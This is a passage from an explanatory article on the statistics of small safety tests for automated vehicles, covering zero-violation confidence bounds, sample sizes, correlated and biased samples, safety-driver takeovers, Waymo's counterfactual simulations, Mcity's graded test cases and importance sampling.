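At 2 seconds, the data are compatible with the vehicle being either clearly worse or better than the human drivers, so the high p-value does not show that they are equally safe.

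*VoLo* (2026), a robotics study with 42 real-robot trials per system, sensibly does not claim that one of its own variants is better, because their intervals overlap heavily, and notes that a larger sample would be necessary. Overlap is only a rough guide, though. The intervals for 0 of 36 and 6 of 36 overlap slightly, between 7.9% and 9.6%, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.025.

Even a change that looks large can be due to chance. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) compares versions of a driving planner on 36 simulated routes. Without one geometric feasibility check, the planner had 17 collisions instead of 10 over almost the same distance, a 70% higher rate per kilometre. If the check made no difference and collisions were independent, 27 collisions would split at least this unevenly about 25% of the time. Both versions drove the same routes,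 so a route-by-route comparison might be more conclusive.

#### How many runs a comparison takes

Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real. For two true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar p$, the usual approximation for the number of runs per system is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

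The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%.

| True rates | Runs per system |
|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 10 |
| 5% and 20% | 76 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,320 |

Fisher's test is more conservative than this approximation and requires about 474 runs per system to separate 5% from 10%. A few dozen runs are enough to distinguish a system that usually fails from one that usually succeeds, but far too few to compare two systems that both do well.

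Morales and Ferreri (2026) give a much lower figure in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*. They simulate pairs of small single-passenger vehicles in a corridor and estimate that separating a 10% stall rate from a 5% one takes roughly 74 runs per version. They state no significance level, power or test. Under the usual assumptions, 74 runs per version would detect that difference only about 20% of the time. Seventy-four runs per version is about right for separating 5% from 20%. It is also close to the 73 runs needed to estimate a single 5% rate to within 5 percentage points, which is an easier task than comparing two rates.

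Their design pairs runs on the same obstacle layout, which can reduce the number of runs needed. But even in the best case, where the better version stalls only in pairs where the other also stalls, the comparison would take about 155 pairs. They are therefore right that their samples are too small to estimate such rates, and the shortfall is larger than their figure implies.

Morales and Ferreri are otherwise unusually open about the problems their small samples caused. After three repairs to their software, they completed twelve runs without a stall. They put the upper bound on the stall rate at roughly 25%, which matches the rule of three; the exact one-sided value is 22%. A one-sided Fisher test against the earlier stall rate of 28% gave a p-value of 0.06. Before that, they had adopted two changes based on six-run comparisons and later withdrew both. One had removed a stall but left a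 vehicle 9 millimetres inside a wall. At a stall rate of 25%, six runs in a row will finish without a stall 18% of the time even if nothing has been repaired. They now check a repair directly by replaying the recorded positions in which a vehicle stalled, and use new runs mainly to look for side effects.

### Published results from 15 to 20 trials

Samples of about 20 are common in research on automated driving, and authors often publish percentages without intervals. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) tests a planner that checks how other drivers respond to it, for example by edging towards a gap. The paper compares it with four simpler planners in 20 simulated runs per scenario, with other drivers ranging from cooperative to uncooperative.

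Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *GUARDAD*, add a safety check to DriveLM, a model that chooses driving actions from camera images and text. They compare a human driver, DriveLM alone, and DriveLM with the check, using 20 trials per condition in which a simulated pedestrian runs into the road. The intervals are wide in both studies:

| Result | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues, left turn: collisions | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
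| The same planner: deadlocks | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% |
| Simpler planner with most deadlocks | 6 of 20 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| Zhang, Yue and colleagues: human driver, collisions | 7 of 20 | 35% | 18% to 57% |
| DriveLM alone, collisions | 13 of 20 | 65% | 43% to 82% |
| DriveLM with the safety check, collisions | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |

In the left turn, the new planner had no collisions, and the four simpler planners each collided in one or two of their 20 runs. A difference of one or two collisions cannot show that the new planner is safer. Even the largest difference in deadlocks, 1 for the new planner against 6 for the worst of the others, gives a p-value of 0.09. The results are stronger for merging from a motorway ramp, where the new planner again had no collisions and the others had between two and five. The comparison with five collisions gives a p-value of 0.047, but with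 four comparisons in the scenario, one such value is weak evidence. The fact that all four simpler planners collided at least once in both scenarios, while the new one never did, is more persuasive.

The same study shows why authors should publish counts as well as percentages. For a third scenario, changing into an occupied lane, Mustafa and colleagues report merge rates of 75%, 37.5%, 56.25% and 62.5% over 20 runs. Twenty runs can only produce multiples of 5%, but all four rates are multiples of 6.25%, so they may come from 16 runs.

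The fall from 65% to 40% in the DriveLM trials is a difference of five collisions. Treating the trials as two independent groups gives a p-value of 0.20 for that difference, and 0.11 for the difference between the human driver and DriveLM alone. But the groups are not independent, because neither version of DriveLM drove. A person drove through the simulated scene in a vehicle set up as a simulator, and Zhang, Yue and colleagues later fed the recorded observations to the model. They counted a collision if neither the model nor the safety check signalled a stop in the 2.5 seconds before the annotated collision time.

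Under that rule, the check can turn a collision into a success but not the reverse, provided the model's own outputs stay the same, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The trials show that the check called for a stop in several cases where the model did not, but they do not measure how often either version would crash, because braking earlier or later would have changed what happened next.

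#### Real vehicles

The closest real-vehicle counterpart to the hypothetical test is *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), which transfers driving software trained in simulation to a full-size electric van. It reports 20 trials in each of three scenarios and counts a safety violation whenever the safety driver intervenes to prevent a collision or a traffic offence. At a stop sign with a pedestrian nearby, one version of the software needed 4 interventions in 20 trials (95% confidence interval 8% to 42%) and the other 16 (58% to 92%). The Fisher p-value is about 0.0004, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if both versions had the same underlying violation rate.

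In ordinary car-following, the same two versions completed 18 and 14 of 20 trials. *Sim2Real-AD* attributes this difference to the noise expected in 20 trials, and the p-value of 0.24 from Fisher's test is consistent with that. *Sim2Real-AD* calls the trials a proof of concept. They used one van at one site on one day, at no more than 15 km/h, so the small p-value at the stop sign establishes a difference under those conditions but not at city speeds.

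*Lab2Car* (2024) describes software that lets experimental planners control a real car. One planner slowed or stopped successfully in all 9 cut-ins and in 6 of 8 trials of following another car. Nine successes without a failure give a one-sided upper bound of 28% on the failure rate. For the 2 failures in 8 trials, the interval is 7% to 59%. The two results are easily compatible with the same underlying failure rate.

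Small tests are much better at proving that a system has a problem than that it is safe. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) staged two dangerous situations on a closed road, 15 times each. The test vehicle failed to react in time to a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstruction in 11 trials (interval 48% to 89%), and failed to avoid a scooter during a left turn in 9 (36% to 80%). Fifteen trials leave the exact rates uncertain, but even the lower limits are far too high for a vehicle that is supposed to handle such situations.

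### What a small clean test is good for

The hypothetical result still shows that the sensors, software, steering and brakes worked together on a real vehicle through 36 encounters with human drivers. A simulation cannot show this because it may omit delays, sensor faults and imprecise brakes. For a new method, completing the test may be the main finding.

Zero violations is also evidence against frequent faults. If a fault caused a violation in 10% of such encounters, 36 independent sequences would have a 98% chance of including at least one violation. At 20%, zero violations would be almost impossible. A team can therefore use a few dozen sequences to decide whether a vehicle is ready for a longer and more expensive test.

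A count of zero can also confirm a large improvement. Suppose an earlier version of the hypothetical vehicle had violated the 1.5-second limit in 9 of 36 comparable sequences, and the new version in none. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.002, which is strong evidence that the new version has a lower violation rate. If the next version also has no violations in 36 sequences, the result will not show whether it has improved further.

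## When the recorded sequences are not a fair sample

The 8% upper bound for 36 sequences without a violation is a best case, because it assumes that the sequences are independent and come from the kind of traffic the claim is about. Small road tests rarely meet both conditions, and failing to meet them tends to make the vehicle look safer than it is.

### Sequences that resemble one another

Suppose three people drove the other cars in the hypothetical test, in twelve sequences each. If one of them always leaves generous gaps, those twelve sequences will probably turn out alike, and the twelfth adds little to the first eleven. Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect:

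$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Here $m$ is the number of sequences per driver, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two sequences with the same driver. It is 0 if sharing a driver makes no difference and 1 if all of a driver's sequences end the same way. With $\rho = 0.2$, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2. Dividing 36 by 3.2 gives an effective sample size of about 11, and the upper bound on the violation rate rises from 8% to about 23%.

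| Drivers | Sequences each | Correlation | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 1 | any | 36 | 8.0% |
| 12 | 3 | 0.2 | 25.7 | 11.0% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.05 | 23.2 | 12.1% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.2 | 11.3 | 23.4% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 41.8% |

The correction is an approximation, and a rough one with only three drivers. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, studies the same problem in texts that share an author, and reduces the effective sample size further when there are few authors. A one-sided version of that adjustment gives the hypothetical test an effective sample size of 3.6 and an upper bound of 57%. Anglin's simulations start at five people, so the 57% is not reliable either. Another approach draws a separate violation rate for each driver from a beta distribution with the same correlation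 of 0.2, which gives a bound of only 16%. All these figures are well above 8%, but three drivers are too few to determine how far above it the bound should be.

The team also can't estimate $\rho$ from a clean record, because without violations there is nothing to correlate. Using the correlation between the lowest TTC values instead can mislead, because $\rho$ must describe whether members of a group fall on the same side of the threshold. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) reports a dataset in which a model's scores for questions about the same paragraph had almost no correlation, but whether they passed the 90th percentile had a correlation of 0.06. The effect of grouping also changes with the threshold. In another dataset, 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations at the median and 621 at the 95th percentile. A correlation estimated from the nine sequences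 below 3 seconds may therefore not apply at 1.5 seconds, so it is safer to publish the bound for several values of $\rho$.

Sequences can also depend on the ones just before them, for instance when a sensor stays misaligned all afternoon. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which a failure follows another failure with probability $\lambda$. If the overall violation rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean sequences is

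$$(1-p)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If half of all violations were immediately followed by another, the upper bound for 36 violation-free sequences would be 13.5%. If every outcome repeated the previous one, the 36 sequences would count as one, and the bound would be 95%. Salako and Zhao apply the model to a safety system for a nuclear power plant and warn that assuming independence can make such assessments "extremely optimistic".

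### Easy sites and daylight

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the failure rate as the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from those the vehicle will meet in operation. Each kind of scenario is therefore weighted by how often it occurs.

Suppose 30% of a vehicle's encounters in service happen after dark, and it violates the TTC limit in 1% of encounters by day and 10% by night. Its overall violation rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%. If the team records all 36 sequences by day, the chance of seeing no violations is 70%. Recording thousands more by day would give an accurate estimate of the 1% daytime rate, which is well below the overall rate.

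A conclusion about "urban driving" drawn from a test at one junction on two dry afternoons is a sign that a published report relies on an unfair sample. Some reports give no times, weather or traffic volumes, so readers can't tell which traffic the rate describes.

Evidence from other conditions may still be useful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle that has driven without failure in winter and will now drive in summer with the same software. In its example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under the paper's deliberately cautious assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones. A team that moves from daylight to darkness has a weaker case, because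 it has no reason to believe that darkness is at least as safe as daylight.

### Drivers who know the plan

Small tests often use colleagues as the other drivers. A colleague may know when the test vehicle will merge and does not want to damage an expensive prototype, so the merge is likely to go more smoothly than with a stranger. Readers should check how many different people drove, who they were and what the team told them, because a description such as "experienced drivers" does not give this information.

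*A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test on a closed track in France, where an automated Renault Zoe and one human-driven car turned left at the same crossroads. A human driver adds variation that a scripted car lacks, but a test with a single opposing car provides little evidence about drivers in general.

Simulator studies can recruit more widely. For *TGLD* (2025), researchers recruited 36 drivers, told them to drive in their natural style and let them decide whether to yield to a merging automated vehicle. Using one sequence from each driver would remove the clustering by driver. However, half of the drivers were aggressive and half defensive, so the two groups would need different weights to estimate a rate for ordinary traffic. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*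 (2025) describes a merging experiment in which, as in real traffic, drivers may not know whether the other car is automated. But because nobody can get hurt in a simulator, participants may accept gaps that they would refuse on the road.

### Discarded runs

Every test has runs that the team can't use, but the sample may be biased if the team decides which ones to discard after seeing how they went. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives a rule for a simulated crossing. A run is valid if the vehicle crosses safely, causes a collision or stops indefinitely. If the simulator itself crashes, the researchers discard the run and repeat it until they have about 50 valid runs for each condition with an injected fault. This excludes simulator failures while keeping collisions and indefinite stops in the sample.

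On the road this distinction is harder to draw. If the planning software freezes in the middle of a merge, the team may call it a technical problem, but a passenger would still have experienced it. Suppose the hypothetical team recorded 40 sequences and discarded four. If all four contained a violation and the other 36 did not, the rate was 10% rather than zero, with an upper bound of 21%. Gaps in the run numbers and undefined references to "valid runs" are signs of discarded runs. A report should give the number of discarded runs and the reason for each.

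### Stopping when the record is clean

A team that restarts its count after every violation will eventually get a clean record. With a true violation rate of 5%, it takes about 107 sequences on average to reach 36 clean ones in a row. Someone who sees only the last 36 would calculate an upper bound of 8% on the violation rate, but a vehicle with a rate of 10% or 20% would have produced the same record given more sequences.

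The usual protection is to fix the amount of driving in advance. ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that can arise even when no component is faulty, contains such a rule. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the target rate and the confidence level determine the required distance, and that the vehicle fails the test if one hazardous event occurs before the end. The route must also cover the relevant scenarios, because driving a fixed distance on an easy road provides little evidence of safety.

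Fixing the test length in advance is not enough if the team can rerun the test without reporting the first result. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that developers may already have tuned a system to pass, and that a zero-failure test needs a defined process for what happens after a failure. For a vehicle, the simplest process is to repair the fault, start a new test from zero and publish both results. Readers should be suspicious of an unexplained total, such as 36, if the report gives no planned number.

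### Software changes between runs

Developers often repair software during a trial, so the 36 sequences may come from several versions of the software. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certified Control* that a record of few accidents over many miles loses its statistical validity as soon as the code changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires testing on the same version that the reliability claim covers, but acknowledges that frequent updates may make the necessary testing infeasible.

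If the hypothetical team drove 12 sequences with the first version, 14 with the second and 10 with the third, only the last 10 count under this rule, and the upper bound is 26%. The rule may be too strict if the update changed only the dashboard display, but a small change to perception or planning can affect every encounter. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a Bayesian method that treats the failure rates before and after a change as two related unknowns. If there is evidence that the new version is an improvement, sequences driven with the old version can then count in part.

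The worst practice is to drop an old software version's violations because the team has "fixed" them, while keeping that version's violation-free sequences. If a trial lasted for months and its report does not identify the software version, readers cannot rule this out. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe a log that would show whether this happened. It records the software version with every decision, along with conditions such as daylight, road surface and speed range, so an assessor can select the entries that match the claim.

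### Takeovers

A safety driver who brakes in time prevents a violation that the test would have counted. *TreeIRL* (2025), which reports road tests of planning software in Las Vegas, therefore uses takeovers as a road metric instead of collisions, because the collision count "will always be 0". In 268 miles, the safety driver never had to prevent a collision with a car ahead or one cutting in, but still took over for safety 15 times, or about once every 18 miles. Four of these takeovers prevented traffic-light violations.

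Takeovers depend on how nervous the safety driver is as well as on how the vehicle drives. When the researchers simulated the same situations without the takeovers, many did not end in a collision. They say this partly explains why TreeIRL's advantage over the other planners was much larger on the road than in simulation.

A team that stops recording at the moment of takeover can also miss a violation that happens just afterwards. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 2,031 takeovers from driver-assistance systems in which the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the lowest TTC was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, average TTC reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the system switched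 off. These were drivers of ordinary cars, and trained safety drivers may react sooner. The team can avoid the problem by recording for several more seconds.

Suppose the safety driver took over in three of the 36 hypothetical sequences, each time before TTC reached 1.5 seconds. The team has three simple ways to count them:

| Treatment of the three takeovers | Violations | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
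| Count them as clean | 0 of 36 | 8.0% |
| Leave them out | 0 of 33 | 8.7% |
| Count them as violations | 3 of 36 | 20% |

Counting sequences in which the safety driver intervened as clean gives the vehicle credit for the driver's braking. Leaving them out also biases the rate, because it removes the encounters that worried the driver most. Counting them all as violations probably overstates the rate, since a careful driver often intervenes when the vehicle would have handled the encounter safely. A more precise rate requires estimating what the vehicle would have done without the intervention.

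### Waymo's 2020 study

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) is the historical model for such an estimate. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, published every contact between its automated vehicles and anything else during more than 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona. Nearly all of this driving was in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. Another 65,000 miles, up to September 2020, had nobody in the driver's seat. The vehicles drove by day and night on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, but not in heavy rain or dust storms. The count even included a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

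For each disengagement, meaning any switch from automated to manual driving, Waymo simulated what would have followed if the operator had not intervened:

1. The simulation ran the driving software on the recorded sensor data to predict the vehicle's path.
2. It compared that path with the recorded movements of the other road users. If they never overlapped, there was no contact.
3. If they did overlap, a model of human collision avoidance replaced the other road user's recorded movement, because that person would probably have reacted to the vehicle's different path.
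4. If there was still contact, Waymo estimated its severity from the speed and angle of impact and the type of object.

In the first step, Waymo used the software version that was running at the time. A newer version would have had an unfair advantage, because its developers had learned from those same disengagements.

The result was 47 contacts, of which Waymo counted 18 as real and 29 as simulated. Its vehicles were involved in 20 real contacts, but Waymo counted two of them as simulated because the simulation predicted a moderately more severe outcome without the operator. Waymo did not expect life-threatening injuries from any of the 47. An airbag deployed or probably would have deployed in eight, five of which were simulated.

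Counting only the real contacts would have given a rate of about 3 per million miles instead of 7.7. It would also have given a misleading picture of the danger:

| Type of contact | Happened | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |

Most of the real contacts were rear-end collisions in which another driver ran into the Waymo vehicle, and the Waymo's operator could do little to prevent these. The operators prevented nearly all the contacts with crossing or turning vehicles, a type of collision that accounts for about a quarter of deaths on comparable American roads.

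#### The weakness of simulated outcomes

Nobody can check a simulated outcome against what would have happened. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that real driving records only one outcome per episode, so its benchmark has to use a simulator, where the same episode can be run twice. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulated contacts might not have occurred, and that some disengagements with no simulated contact might have led to contact, for example if the other driver had been distracted at the critical moment.

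In simulation, more than 99.9% of disengagements ended without contact. Since 27 disengagements became contacts only in simulation, there must have been at least 27,000 disengagements. If one in a thousand of the no-contact results were wrong, the count would be missing at least 27 contacts, about as many as were found in simulation.

The result also depends on how the simulated road users behave. If they only repeat their recorded movements, there can be too many collisions. *TreeIRL* gives the example of an automated vehicle that drives slightly slower than the recorded one and is hit from behind because the simulated traffic can't react to it. If the simulated road users are too good at avoiding collisions, there are too few. In a pilot for *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), a standard car-following model produced no contacts when the leader braked, because the simulated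 follower always kept a large gap.

Waymo's models accounted for human reaction times and limits on braking and steering, but they produced a single response in each situation. Real drivers vary, and a half-second difference can determine whether vehicles make contact. One of the 29 simulated contacts was a head-on collision with a car on the wrong side of the road. In the simulation, the Waymo vehicle stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph. That result assumes the other driver would not have reacted, which Waymo inferred from how they were driving. The behaviour models are also proprietary, so outsiders can read the assumptions but can't rerun the simulations with different ones.

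A small team can handle this more openly because it has only a few takeovers to examine. It could simulate each of the three takeovers in the hypothetical test with several reaction times for the other driver, and publish the number of violations for each reaction time. If TTC stays above 1.5 seconds in two of them at every reaction time, and falls below it in the third only when the other driver reacts slowly, the team should report the three takeovers and either zero or one violation in 36, depending on the assumed reaction time.

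## Designing a test so that few runs say more

The 8% bound for 36 clean sequences gives every sequence equal weight, whether the other driver forced the test vehicle to brake hard or left it plenty of room. Almost any vehicle stays within the limit in an easy encounter, so a clean result there is weak evidence that it drives well. A team that can't do more runs can choose harder ones, record more than pass or fail, choose a better point to stop testing, or add simulated runs. Each option requires assumptions that a plain count of random encounters does not.

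### Grading cases by the braking they require

Henry Liu and colleagues at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, published a detailed design of this kind in October 2026. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* sets out the method. *Part II* applies it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program, and more briefly to a Tesla. The assessment combines a competency test, which puts the vehicle through predetermined situations much like a driving licence test, and a driving test, in which the vehicle drives laps through simulated traffic.

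The competency test covers 14 skills, such as responding to a cut-in or turning left across oncoming traffic. A few starting conditions define each case. For a cut-in, they are the gap and the speed difference when the other car begins to move over. The researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic to see which combinations occur, then graded the combinations by how hard the test vehicle would have to brake to avoid a collision. The last column of the table uses the usual formula for required deceleration to show what the grades mean when the other car is 5 m/s slower.

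| Grade | Required braking | Compared with human braking in cut-ins | Gap to a car 5 m/s slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial (not tested) | Up to 0.27 m/s² | Gentlest 20% | Over 46 m |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 m/s² | Next 70% | 6.4 to 46 m |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 m/s² | Hardest 10%, without the top 1% | 2.8 to 6.4 m |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 m/s² | Hardest 1% | 1.8 to 2.8 m |
| Infeasible (not tested) | Over 7.06 m/s² | More than tyres can deliver on a dry road | Under 1.8 m |

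The testers leave out both extremes, because nearly every vehicle would pass the trivial cases and none could pass the infeasible ones. They place cases most densely in the high grade. The full test has 783 cases, and the vehicle runs each one three times because its software does not behave the same way every time. The vehicle fails the skill if it collides in any run.

### Does a passed case vouch for its neighbours?

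No test can include every combination of gap and speed. Part I therefore assumes that a vehicle that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, and that this holds over a shorter distance when the case is hard. If $\delta(c)$ is the risk assigned to the starting conditions $c$, a passed case covers a neighbourhood with radius

$$\gamma(c) = \frac{1}{\delta(c)}.$$

Suppose the speeds are fixed and only the gap varies, from 4 to 16 metres. Below 10 metres, a passed case covers gaps within half a metre of the one tested, and above 10 metres it covers gaps within 2 metres. Six cases then cover the hard half of the range, and two cover the easy half.

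After $n$ passed cases, the confidence that the vehicle has the skill is

$$\text{Conf}(n) = 1 - \int_{C} p(c)\,q(c)\,dc.$$

Here $C$ is the region that the neighbourhoods cover, $p(c)$ is the remaining probability of a failure at $c$ given the nearby cases already passed, and $q(c)$ is a weight proportional to the radius. The testers add cases until the confidence exceeds a target (95% in Part II).

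This 95% differs in kind from the 95% in the zero-violation bound. The bound relies on random sampling and needs no knowledge of where the failures lie, whereas the Mcity figure relies on $p(c)$, which nobody has measured. In their cut-in example, the researchers set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The formula as printed then gives 100% confidence after a single pass, because it averages only over the region that passed cases cover. The 95% must therefore depend on further choices about how much of the space to cover. The weights also favour easy cases, which have the largest radius, although failures are more likely in hard ones.

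Some of the Mcity results contradict the assumption. In one skill, an oncoming car drifts into the test vehicle's lane. Four of these cases began with a TTC between 2.18 and 2.28 seconds. Autoware avoided a collision in all three runs of one case and collided in all nine runs of the other three. Cases with similar TTCs can still differ in speed and distance, so these may not have been close neighbours. But results also differed between runs of the same case. In one encounter with a right-turning car, Autoware braked and avoided a collision in the first run. In the other two runs, the initial TTC was less than a tenth of a second shorter, and Autoware did not brake.

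*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* reports that behaviour does not always change smoothly between neighbouring test cases, and cites a survey that found no method for ensuring that it does. A passed case is still some evidence about similar ones, because stopping distance changes gradually with speed. But software can switch abruptly from braking to not braking, and a grid of passed cases can miss the point where this happens.

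### What the competency test found

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills: responding to a cut-in, following another car, responding to a car that drifts over from the next lane, yielding to a pedestrian at a crosswalk, stopping for a car that partly blocks the lane, and obeying a traffic light. It failed the other eight, and its collision rates on those differed greatly. The last column of the table shows how often a set of 36 independent runs at the same collision rate would have had no collisions.

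| Failed skill | Cases | Runs with a collision | Chance of none in 36 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% | under 0.01% |
| Oncoming car drifting into the lane | 51 | 71.2% | under 0.01% |
| Oncoming car turning left across the path | 99 | 55.6% | under 0.01% |
| Car merging into a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% | under 0.01% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32.4% | under 0.01% |
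| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% | 8% |
| Right-turning car | 72 | 2.8% | 36% |
| Unprotected left turn | 91 | 2.56% | 39% |

A few dozen runs would almost certainly have exposed the first five weaknesses, but could easily have missed the last two. In the unprotected left turn, where the vehicle has to find a gap in oncoming traffic, 7 of 273 runs ended in a collision. All seven began with a TTC of 1.11 seconds or less. Every run that began with a TTC above 1.64 seconds ended with a PET of at least 4.2 seconds. A test that always gave the vehicle plenty of time would probably have found nothing, however many runs it included.

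Running each case three times adds less information than the number of runs suggests. When an oncoming car turned left across its path, Autoware collided in all three runs of 55 cases and in no run of the other 44, so the 297 runs gave about as much information as 99 would have. In the unprotected left turn, where Autoware's behaviour varied more, the seven collisions came from five of the 91 cases. A team that picked 12 of those cases at random and ran each three times would have seen no collision 48% of the time, compared with 35% if it had run 36 random cases once each. When few runs are possible, new cases usually add more information than repeats, though a few repeats are needed to find out how much the software varies.

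#### Ten cases on the track

The researchers also tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's supervised driving software. They used a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms low enough for the Tesla to drive over. Five cases tested how the Tesla responded to a left-turning car, and five tested how it responded to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The cases included at least one from every tested grade, and the Tesla passed all ten.

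If the ten cases were a random sample of encounters, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 26%. But the researchers chose them to include hard ones, which makes the result more informative about weak systems. A vehicle that failed these two skills as often as Autoware did in simulation would pass ten such cases less than once in 100,000 attempts. The comparison is loose, since the Tesla drove faster and used its own cameras while Autoware ran in a simulator. Still, ten hard cases can distinguish a vehicle that usually copes from one that usually crashes, though not a failure rate of 1% from one of 10%, and they provide no evidence about the other 12 skills.

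### Importance sampling

A test made of hard cases produces more violations than ordinary traffic does, so its raw violation rate is too high for everyday driving. Importance sampling corrects this by giving each sequence a weight. Suppose the hypothetical team wants to plan 36 new sequences in this way:

1. It estimates how often each kind of encounter occurs in ordinary traffic. Hard cut-ins make up 1% of encounters, and ordinary encounters the other 99%.
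2. It chooses a different mix for the test, with 18 hard cut-ins and 18 ordinary encounters, so each kind makes up 50%.
3. It divides the share in traffic by the share in the test. A hard cut-in gets a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and an ordinary encounter gets 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98.
4. It adds up the weights of the sequences with a violation and divides by 36.

In symbols, with $P(x)$ for the probability of sequence $x$ in traffic, $q(x)$ for its probability in the test, and $V(x)$ equal to 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise,

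$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,V(x_i).$$

If the vehicle breaks the limit in 4 of the 18 hard cut-ins and in no ordinary encounter, the raw rate is 4 / 36, or 11.1%. The weighted rate is 4 × 0.02 / 36, or 0.22%.

Oversampling hard cut-ins can greatly reduce the number of encounters needed. Suppose hard cut-ins make up 1% of encounters and have a true violation rate of 20%, while all other encounters have a rate of zero. The overall rate is then 0.2%, and a random sample of 36 encounters would contain no violation 93% of the time. To estimate the overall rate with a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, the team would need about 12,500 random encounters, but only 200 if half were hard cut-ins. According to *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risk, the sample size needed for methods such as importance sampling can grow as slowly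 as the logarithm of the event's rarity in favourable settings.

The weights also make the estimate very sensitive to violations in ordinary encounters. A single one would add 1.98 / 36, or 5.5 percentage points, far more than all four hard cut-ins contribute together. Eighteen ordinary encounters without a violation leave an upper bound of 15% on the violation rate in such encounters. The 0.22% estimate is therefore credible only if the team has other evidence that the vehicle almost never breaks the limit in them. Importance sampling saves runs when testers already know roughly where the failures are, but it can mislead them if they are wrong.

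Finding failures is easier than estimating their rate. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies two search methods to a commercial self-driving truck system in simulation. Both found rare failures where plain random testing found none. Developers can use such failures to repair the software without knowing how often they occur on the road. Estimating a rate also requires the sampling weights, which depend on realistic traffic data. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that existing simulations of dangerous situations distort drivers' behaviour, the vehicles' motion and the mix of situations. Its method looks up real crashes that resemble the simulated scene and uses them to guide what happens next.

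On public roads, the weights are hard to obtain because traffic, weather and route layout involve too many variables for anyone to say how likely each combination is. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* found no study that had applied importance sampling to road testing.

### The Mcity driving test

The driving test applies importance sampling to whole laps of a simulated course with six junctions with traffic lights, three roundabouts and a stretch of main road. At every moment, the software scores the surrounding cars to find the one that could most easily cause a crash. For each manoeuvre open to a car, it multiplies how often human drivers make that manoeuvre by the chance that it would lead to a crash. It then makes the dangerous manoeuvres of the highest-scoring car more likely and leaves the other cars' behaviour unchanged.

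Suppose a driver normally has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in at a given moment, and the test raises this to 1 in 10. If the driver cuts in, the weight of the lap is multiplied by 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. If not, it is multiplied by 0.9999 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11. The weight of the lap is the product of all such factors from start to finish.

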